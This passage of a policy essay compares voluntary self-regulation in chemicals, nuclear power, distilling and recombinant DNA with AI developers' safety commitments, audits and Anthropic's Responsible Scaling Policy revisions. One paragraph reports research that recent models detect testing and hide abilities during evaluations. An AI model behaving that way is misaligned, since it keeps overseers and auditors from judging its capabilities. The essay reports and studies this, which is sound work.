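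Third-party certification had no measurable effect on the results of voluntary programmes in two studies. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, comparing members with non-members before and after certification was introduced, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

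Certification may have helped more than these results show, because some members could have improved between 2002 and 2005 knowing that the auditors were coming. But the auditors certified management practices, and a company can have excellent procedures for managing pollution and still pollute a lot. The outside auditors whom AI developers have agreed to hire could make the same mistake if they check only that a company has a process for assessing risk.

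### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. The standard account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on well over a hundred interviews. The title refers to the companies' shared risk that an accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them.

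*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the US commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the institute worked at the time. Every two years, about 20 inspectors visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. Some were permanent staff and others were on loan from the industry, though never from the company under inspection. They spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks preparing and writing up their findings. The institute then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown.

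Once a year the institute's president read out every plant's grade to the chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The public never saw the grades, but the executives could put pressure on a bad operator, and hearing the grades together was enough to give them a shared reference point.

The grades also affected insurance premiums, because an insurer owned by the operators covered damage to their plants and charged less for plants with good grades. A company that left the institute would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none had ever left. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, traces the operators' interest in each other's safety to the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on liability for nuclear accidents that in effect makes them insure each other.

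None of this was enough at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where operators were sleeping while on duty. From December 1984 the institute's inspectors reported serious problems. The institute sent letters and arranged further inspections and meetings, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by the institute then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

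The episode made the institute's reputation, but more than two years of pressure from other operators had failed before the regulator stepped in. King and Lenox make a similar point in explaining why the institute did better than Responsible Care, citing Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also note that regulation had reduced competition between the utilities, which made it easier for them to share knowledge.

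According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. It is hard to say how much of this improvement the institute achieved, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and federal regulation was changing too. Rees's interviews are better evidence of how the institute influenced people than of how many accidents it prevented. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused the institute of inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

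The commission wanted the offshore oil industry to set up something similar but expected it to be harder. Oil companies are more varied than nuclear utilities, guard their technology from rivals and worry that cooperation might break antitrust law. AI developers are closer to oil companies in at least the last two respects.

### How the distillers' ban ended

American distillers agreed in 1936 not to advertise spirits on radio and extended the ban to television in 1948, though no law required either. Prohibition had ended only in 1933, and politicians kept proposing to restrict liquor advertising, so the distillers had good reason to look responsible. Broadcasters' own voluntary code also kept spirits off television until the early 1980s, when they abandoned the code after an antitrust case about other parts of it.

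The distillers' rule was clear, and anyone with a television could spot a breach. But beer and wine producers had never accepted the ban, and they advertised heavily while sales of spirits declined. In June 1996 Seagram broke the ban by advertising Crown Royal whisky on television in Corpus Christi, Texas. Seagram argued that a standard serving of spirits contains no more alcohol than one of beer or wine, so the law and broadcasters should treat all three alike.

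President Clinton publicly urged Seagram to reconsider, but its fellow distillers did not punish it. On 7 November, about five months after the Texas advertisement openly breached the ban, their trade association dropped the ban for everyone. The promise had lasted 60 years on radio and 48 on television.

Everybody knew what Seagram had done, so detection was not the problem. In a repeated game, joint restraint holds only if the members prefer it to all of them advertising. By 1996 the distillers no longer seem to have preferred it, because they were losing customers to companies outside the agreement. Seagram's rivals could retaliate only by advertising too, which many of them probably wanted to do anyway. AI developers that lose business to a company outside their agreement could also stop preferring joint restraint.

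Part of the restraint survived after 1996 because the big national networks went on refusing liquor advertisements. NBC agreed to take them in December 2001 but reversed the decision the following March after protests from members of Congress and campaign groups. A promise may last longer if breaking it requires the help of another company that has its own reasons to refuse.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

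In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

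Researchers appear to have respected the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the field, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, and institutions that ignored them could lose their grants.

This is probably the best example of people holding back a promising technology without a law, but the conditions were unusually easy. The strict pause lasted only about seven months. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and several of the scientists best placed to do them had signed the letter. There was also little money in the field yet, as Genentech, its first big company, was not founded until April 1976. And the letter had asked the NIH to consider drawing up guidelines, so researchers could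 expect their main funder to take an interest.

Some people broke the rules once the stakes were higher. In 1977 it emerged that researchers in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it. They destroyed the material and started again. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an experimental gene treatment on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH later withdrew some of his funding.

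Private companies did not depend on federal grants, so the guidelines did not bind them, although most said they would comply. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s to extend the guidelines to companies but passed none. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone there.

### How much the regulator contributed

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and also if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

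Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's sense of obligation but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. But regulators don't choose whom to watch or threaten at random, so part of the pattern may reflect the kinds of company they chose. If the finding about threats is right, a government that threatens AI developers into making a pledge may get less from it than one that regularly inspects developers who volunteered.

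The Deepwater Horizon commission describes two cases in which regulators largely let companies regulate themselves. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities handled toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan after the EPA backed away from regulating it. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The commission chose these cases as warnings, so they don't show how often such arrangements fail.

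In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King concludes from research on many programmes that effective ones discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially, and give members a place to negotiate new rules. Responsible Care gained impartial checks in 2005 and still showed no measurable improvement. Checks probably need someone to act on what they reveal, as the insurer and the NRC did with the nuclear institute's findings.

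Penalties may matter even to companies that are willing to comply. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, suggests that most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on someone forcing the few free riders to join in. This fits the laboratory evidence on conditional cooperators.

The nuclear institute and the DNA pause are the clearest successes, but a government body backed both, so they are weak evidence that companies would restrain themselves without a regulator. The fall in chemical accidents is better evidence, because federal safety rules applied to both members and non-members and so cannot easily explain the difference between the two groups. However, estimates of that fall vary widely, and companies already wanted to avoid accidents.

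The nuclear industry may soon provide a more direct test. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes changes that, together with other recent and proposed cuts, reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified reducing inspections by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. Several new reactor companies are hesitating to join the institute. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined the institute's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to another said it was "too early" to commit fully until the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

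## Audits of whether AI developers keep their commitments

King and Lenox could check the chemical companies' promises against pollution reports that factories had to file by law. Nobody has comparable figures for AI developers, so anyone auditing their commitments must rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

The most detailed audit covers the commitments companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They used the pledge's own wording to turn its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They did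 not count leaks or press reports.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 per cent. (A table in the same paper puts this average at 23 per cent. The difference is Palantir, which has full marks in the table and none in the text.)

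One of the three indicators for weight security covered the companies' promise of a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions such a programme. Amazon got zero because the researchers found nothing that applied specifically to its Nova models. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also got zero.

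Companies of that size probably have some way to catch employees who steal from them. A score of zero means that the search found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to tell the public what they had done. A company may also have good reasons not to describe its defences against spies.

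A point is also not proof that a company kept its word. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, while noting that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Anthropic received all four points for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures because its models produce neither. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 80 to 77 per cent. All 16 companies got a point for describing what their models can do, which companies would want to do anyway to sell their models.

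The scores also depend on judgement. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 decisions, compared with about half if they had scored at random. The whole team then discussed the disagreements, many of which came from the pledge's vague wording.

The study can't show how much difference the pledge made, because it has no scores from before the pledge and none for companies that never signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. But the six include the biggest developers, which might have tested their models and reported the results without promising to. The results also describe the companies as they were in 2024, when Anthropic's leading model was Claude 3.5 and Apple had been a signatory for only five months.

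### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to audit because they came with a deadline, the summit in France in early 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds in its framework.

Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a newsletter post written at the summit, lists new frameworks that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published just before the deadline. The Midas Project nevertheless concluded that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly met the commitment in full, including Meta and xAI, which had both published frameworks. The project's best grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and it found the risk thresholds vague at every company, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New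 Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

METR eventually counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Besides Mistral, Zhipu and Inflection, the signatories without one in late 2025 were 01.AI and Minimax from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. IBM and Samsung were hard to classify. METR notes that IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung had a framework for its on-device AI.

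The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026. Their promise was public and the deadline had passed sixteen months earlier, so this is one of the clearest breaches on record. Neither company seems to have suffered much for it beyond a poor grade. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, since it signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to send their frameworks to officials but not always to publish them.

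An auditor can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but will find it much harder to check whether the company follows it. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having implemented most of their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. However, the listing for Anthropic is based on the company's own answer to a survey.

### Grades from outside experts

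The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes its index twice a year. According to its July 2026 summary, the index is meant to create "reputational pressure" by making companies' practices visible and comparable. For that edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count.

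The Future of Life Institute has graded AI developers again since its *AI Safety Index* (2025) of December. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade any developer received for preparing to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities was a D+. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, although its score hardly changed, from 2.31 to 2.28 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer since December, so small changes probably mean very little, but xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 was large enough to be meaningful.

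The index is only partly an audit of commitments, because a company can lose marks without breaking a promise, for example by working with the military. The indicators also include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that release their models' weights, because their customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. That may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers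 share its concerns. Those views may make the grades harsh but don't obviously favour one company over another.

Companies said little of substance about the December edition. A spokesperson for Google DeepMind told Euronews (2025) that it took a "rigorous, science-led approach" and pointed to its framework. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

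SaferAI, a non-profit that rates safety frameworks, marks more strictly. In 2025 it rated no company's risk management better than "weak". Its researchers also wrote *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assessed the twelve frameworks it found that December against 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from each of the twelve would have scored only 52 per cent.

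These ratings are not independent of each other. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own grades on frameworks, although its reviewers decided the marks. Even so, the same companies look very different depending on who is marking:

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments, end of 2024 | SaferAI: risk management, 2025 | Future of Life Institute: safety framework, July 2026 | Future of Life Institute: overall, July 2026 |
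|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 35% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 22% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 18% | D | F |

The figures are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic could publish evidence that it kept most of its promises to the White House and still have a policy that would seem weak by the nuclear industry's standards. But Anthropic and its critics can each quote an accurate figure, which makes it harder for the public to agree on whether the company is doing well.

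SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google did some good safety research but scored low because its policies contained few solid commitments. Ratings like this give companies a reason to promise more. The law on deception discourages them from doing so, and is probably the stronger influence because a lawsuit costs a company much more than a bad rating.

### When Google's safety report was due

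Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it "experimental". Within days anyone could use it for free. Google had not yet published a model card, which describes a model and the safety tests its developer has run. It published a six-page card on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, had said in April that the company had tested the model before releasing it and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Google published the card before it declared the model generally available in June, which was earlier than Doshi had said it would.

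At Seoul, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be open about how they carried out their commitments, but they set no deadline for publishing the results of each assessment. The White House commitments called for a report on every significant public release, also without a deadline. According to the excerpts in Wang and colleagues, these reports should include the results of tests of "the model's fitness for deployment".

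That phrase supports the critics' case, because people need to know whether a model is fit for use before they use it. If calling a release "experimental" postpones the duty to report, a company can release a model to millions of people and decide for itself when the duty begins. Google's explanation would also have been more convincing if the company had already published a model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been generally available since February. However, the commitments set no deadline, so the three-week delay violated their purpose more clearly than their wording.

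Google argued that it had kept the rule rather than denying that the rule existed, which would be a good sign for a constitutional convention. OpenAI did the same in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said it didn't need one because the model was not at the frontier. Both companies accepted a duty to report on important models, but each decided for itself when the duty applied. California has since required the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, which removes the uncertainty about timing for those developers.

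### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Safety frameworks have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In Weingast's theory, people can act together against a rule-breaker only if they share a public standard for recognising a breach. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), a comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have similar "bones", but the three companies set different thresholds for biological weapons.

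The table compares the 2025 versions because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Each row paraphrases the first threshold that triggers stronger precautions against biological weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Meaningful help for people with basic relevant training to create a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Help for people with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale |
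| Required precaution | Stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the weights | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release, and stronger security | A written case, approved before release, that the risk is acceptable, and a recommended level of security |
| Who judges | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal body |

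Suppose a model greatly helps a biology graduate grow a known pathogen but gives no help with spreading it. OpenAI's threshold concerns creating the threat, so releasing the model without the required safeguards would violate OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's threshold concerns people who both acquire a weapon and use it, so the same release might not break Anthropic's promises. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much extra harm to expect, and honest analysts could easily disagree about that.

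OpenAI's reference to 2021 prevents the company from arguing that its model adds little to the help people can already get from rival models. Under a framework without a fixed date, a developer could make that argument, and it would sound more convincing as rival models became more dangerous. A release that broke OpenAI's framework could therefore be acceptable under one that compared the model with others on the market.

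The differences may matter less than the wording suggests, because developers have sometimes acted before they were sure. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent that July. These two decisions are better evidence of good faith than any of the scores, since both companies made some sacrifice without proof that they had to. But the sacrifice was fairly small. Blocking dangerous questions about biology annoys some legitimate researchers, whereas a company that holds back a leading model could lose its place in the market.

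All three companies also judge for themselves whether they have kept their commitments. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI because its leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They found that Meta's framework gives its board no power over such decisions, and that xAI's doesn't specify who makes them. They credited Anthropic with arranging for outsiders to review its risk reports and check whether it follows its procedures. An outsider would usually need the test results to prove a company's judgement wrong, and the company decides how much of them to publish.

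Publishing more information would help, but perhaps not enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability that requires outsiders to be able to see what an organisation did, and a competent body to be able to make it explain itself and to impose consequences. Indices and ratings give outsiders part of the information, but no power to demand an explanation. Rost also points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. If a model hides an ability during a test, even an auditor with access to all the company's records may be unable to tell whether the model has crossed a threshold.

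A common threshold could also be useful in court. Wildeford notes that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a widespread voluntary practice can become the standard of reasonable care. Twelve companies with frameworks could provide such a standard for the practices they share, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release, but not yet for how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

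## How developers changed commitments that became costly

An auditor compares a company's conduct with the current text of its promises, so a company that rewrites a promise before breaking it can still score well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case to study, because Anthropic (2026) keeps old versions online with notes on what changed.

### The promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) made "a public commitment to a concrete framework" that would "evolve over time". The policy sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. If models improved faster than the company could put the precautions in place, it would pause scaling (training more powerful models) "and/or" delay their release. Read strictly, "and/or" might have let the company keep training while it delayed a release.

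Anthropic did not encourage that reading. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said Anthropic was adopting the policy unilaterally. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if precautions fall behind. At the UK's AI safety summit, Anthropic said that if a model had certain dangerous capabilities, it would not release that model or train a more powerful one until safeguards were in place.

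*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, notes one narrow exception. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

### Nine versions in three years

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause or delay if precautions lag |
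| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | General standards in place of detailed tests and precautions; wider exception for rivals' conduct |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New capability thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause; promises tied to competitors |
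| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; statement that Anthropic may still pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for Anthropic's trustees over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold revised again; fewer staff see full risk reports |

Some early changes followed a lapse. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months, and in 2024 the company finished a round three days late. It disclosed this itself, along with three other shortfalls, and then extended the interval to six months because rushing made the tests worse. That reason is sensible, but the company still doubled the time allowed after missing a deadline.

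Version 2.0 also softened what Anthropic had to do if a model needed the third level of precautions before they were ready. The company promised to reduce the risk to acceptable levels by other means until then. In version 2.1, Anthropic withdrew a promise to define each level's tests by the time it built models of the level below. Less than two months later, it applied the third level's precautions for the first time, and it never clearly defined the fourth level.

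Anthropic narrowed the third level's security standard in version 2.2 of its policy, in the same month that it first had to meet that standard. The company argued that the main danger at that level was large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. Each of these changes is defensible, but several made the policy easier to keep as Anthropic's models approached the next level. They resemble the gradual reinterpretation that weakened some constitutional conventions, except that Anthropic recorded each change in a public log.

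Despite these changes, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept its central public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, justifies dropping the promise by pointing to a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each party leave everyone worse off. Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

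The new version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against helping people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strict precautions that it could relax if its rivals did worse. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if its rivals do better or if it has a clear lead.

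Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists goals that are not "hard commitments" but on which the company will publicly grade itself. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from its released models and from some that it uses only internally. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks its rivals are already creating, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

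Anthropic rewrote the policy as its models approached one of the old thresholds. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

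### Promises that depend on competitors

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains three commitments that apply only if rivals meet, or lag behind, a stated condition. Two of them concern a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic's promise applies if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a company eight months ahead would delay for at most about eight months.

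If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every relevant rival can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed the rivals' overall level of protection, as far as it can judge that level, and delay its own highly capable models until it does. The relevant rivals are those that have a highly capable model or soon will.

If one rival adopts a better precaution, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do at least as well, provided there is strong evidence that the precaution is a significant improvement on its own and that Anthropic could adopt it at no greater cost or effort than the rival. Anthropic does not promise to delay anything.

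Anthropic judges whether each condition holds. It warns in the appendix that it will often lack the information to do this and will have to use its best judgment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees and interprets the policy, make the final decision on risk assessments and on plans to develop or release a model. Outside reviewers may comment on a Risk Report but cannot rule that one of the promises has come into force.

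The first two promises leave a large gap. If three rivals are about to build highly capable models, two with excellent precautions and one with poor ones, Anthropic has not promised to delay, because it has no clear lead and not all of its rivals are safe. Appendix A also releases Anthropic from the promise to wait if it cannot tell how safe the third rival is, whereas under the old policy it treated doubt about its own models as a reason to apply stronger protections.

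Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model has also changed. In April 2026 the company clarified that the threshold was a doubling in the rate of progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement and says this has been hard to define. That is believable, but both promises to delay depend on the definition, so each change can alter when they take effect.

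Since April the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and in version 3.4 Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Any company is free to pause without first promising to.

### How close this comes to a coordination convention

The second promise is the closest to a coordination convention. It suits a developer that would hold back if it were sure its rivals would too. But Anthropic has to be sure of every rival. If "strong evidence" meant 90 per cent confidence that five rivals were all safe, and they acted independently, Anthropic would need to be about 98 per cent sure of each one.

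One developer has to take precautions before the others do. Anthropic partly deals with this by keeping some precautions regardless of what other developers do, and by saying it will invest in showing others how safe its models are.

The other two promises are less like a coordination convention. A developer with a clear lead can hold back without expecting others to do the same, because nobody is close enough to overtake it quickly. The promise to copy better precautions could gradually raise standards across an industry, but only for precautions that are not too burdensome to adopt.

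Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, Karnofsky (2026) says that the appendix tries to "signal intentions" and that solving a coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He does not think the race to powerful AI is a coordination problem. In his view, some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

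In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival would also see an opportunity in the other side's restraint, but both sides would still prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Karnofsky apparently doubts that all of Anthropic's rivals have that preference. If he is right, conditional promises cannot hold the group together, just as the distillers' agreement failed once its members preferred that they all advertise. Several rival leaders supported Dario Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026, which is some evidence against Karnofsky's view, though they give up little by supporting a slowdown before it begins.

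### The defence: rigid promises were a mistake

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He says a voluntary pause was never one of the policies' main goals. They were supposed to make companies prepare precautions urgently, test practices that governments might later require, and build agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead.

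He thinks the old policy partly achieved the first of those goals. Making models reliably refuse dangerous biology questions takes cooperation between many departments with other priorities, and a clear public goal backed by the company's leaders helped secure it. According to Anthropic (2026), the policy also encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and informed laws such as California's.

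The higher levels worked badly because nobody knew how to reach them. Most people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models became capable enough, and Anthropic's leaders thought models could well reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have this protection ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest security level it defined "currently not possible".

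The people assessing the risk also faced pressure, because the company might have to stop work if they concluded that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. This seems to be his best argument. A company that judges its own models will be less candid about danger if candour could force it to stop work, and the public may then learn less than it would under a weaker promise.

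Karnofsky and Anthropic also found the evidence less clear than they had expected. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies take so long that better models are available before the studies finish. A company that paused on such evidence would struggle to persuade anyone else to follow, and Karnofsky expects it would look "deluded and over-alarmist".

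The claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe is harder to assess. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone still made a catastrophe less likely, but the model treats the labs as equally careful and leaves out any benefit from a careful lab's research or influence. Anthropic's argument holds only if those benefits outweigh the danger its own models add. They may, but Anthropic is not well placed to judge because it sells the models.

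### The criticism: people had relied on the promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanked Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its promises, but still held that it had broken them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, responded to a complaint that the first version did not make clear when the company would pause. He said the conditions were "very clear" and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy". Hubinger has since said that he was describing what the conditions were and had not promised that they would never change.

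Another employee, Drake Thomas, thinks the new policy is better but accepts part of the criticism. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many of its staff, including himself, made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". Karnofsky also says Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

People may have acted on that impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, said that Anthropic's staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment but disputed the last point, because he thought the promises were meant to make similar laws more likely. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, revising the policy openly in 2026 did not help campaigners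 who had already missed their best chance of getting a law.

The change was larger than its defenders suggest when they reply that the promise was always conditional. Version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements only if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may reach a dangerous threshold first and carry on, as long as its lead is small or uncertain.

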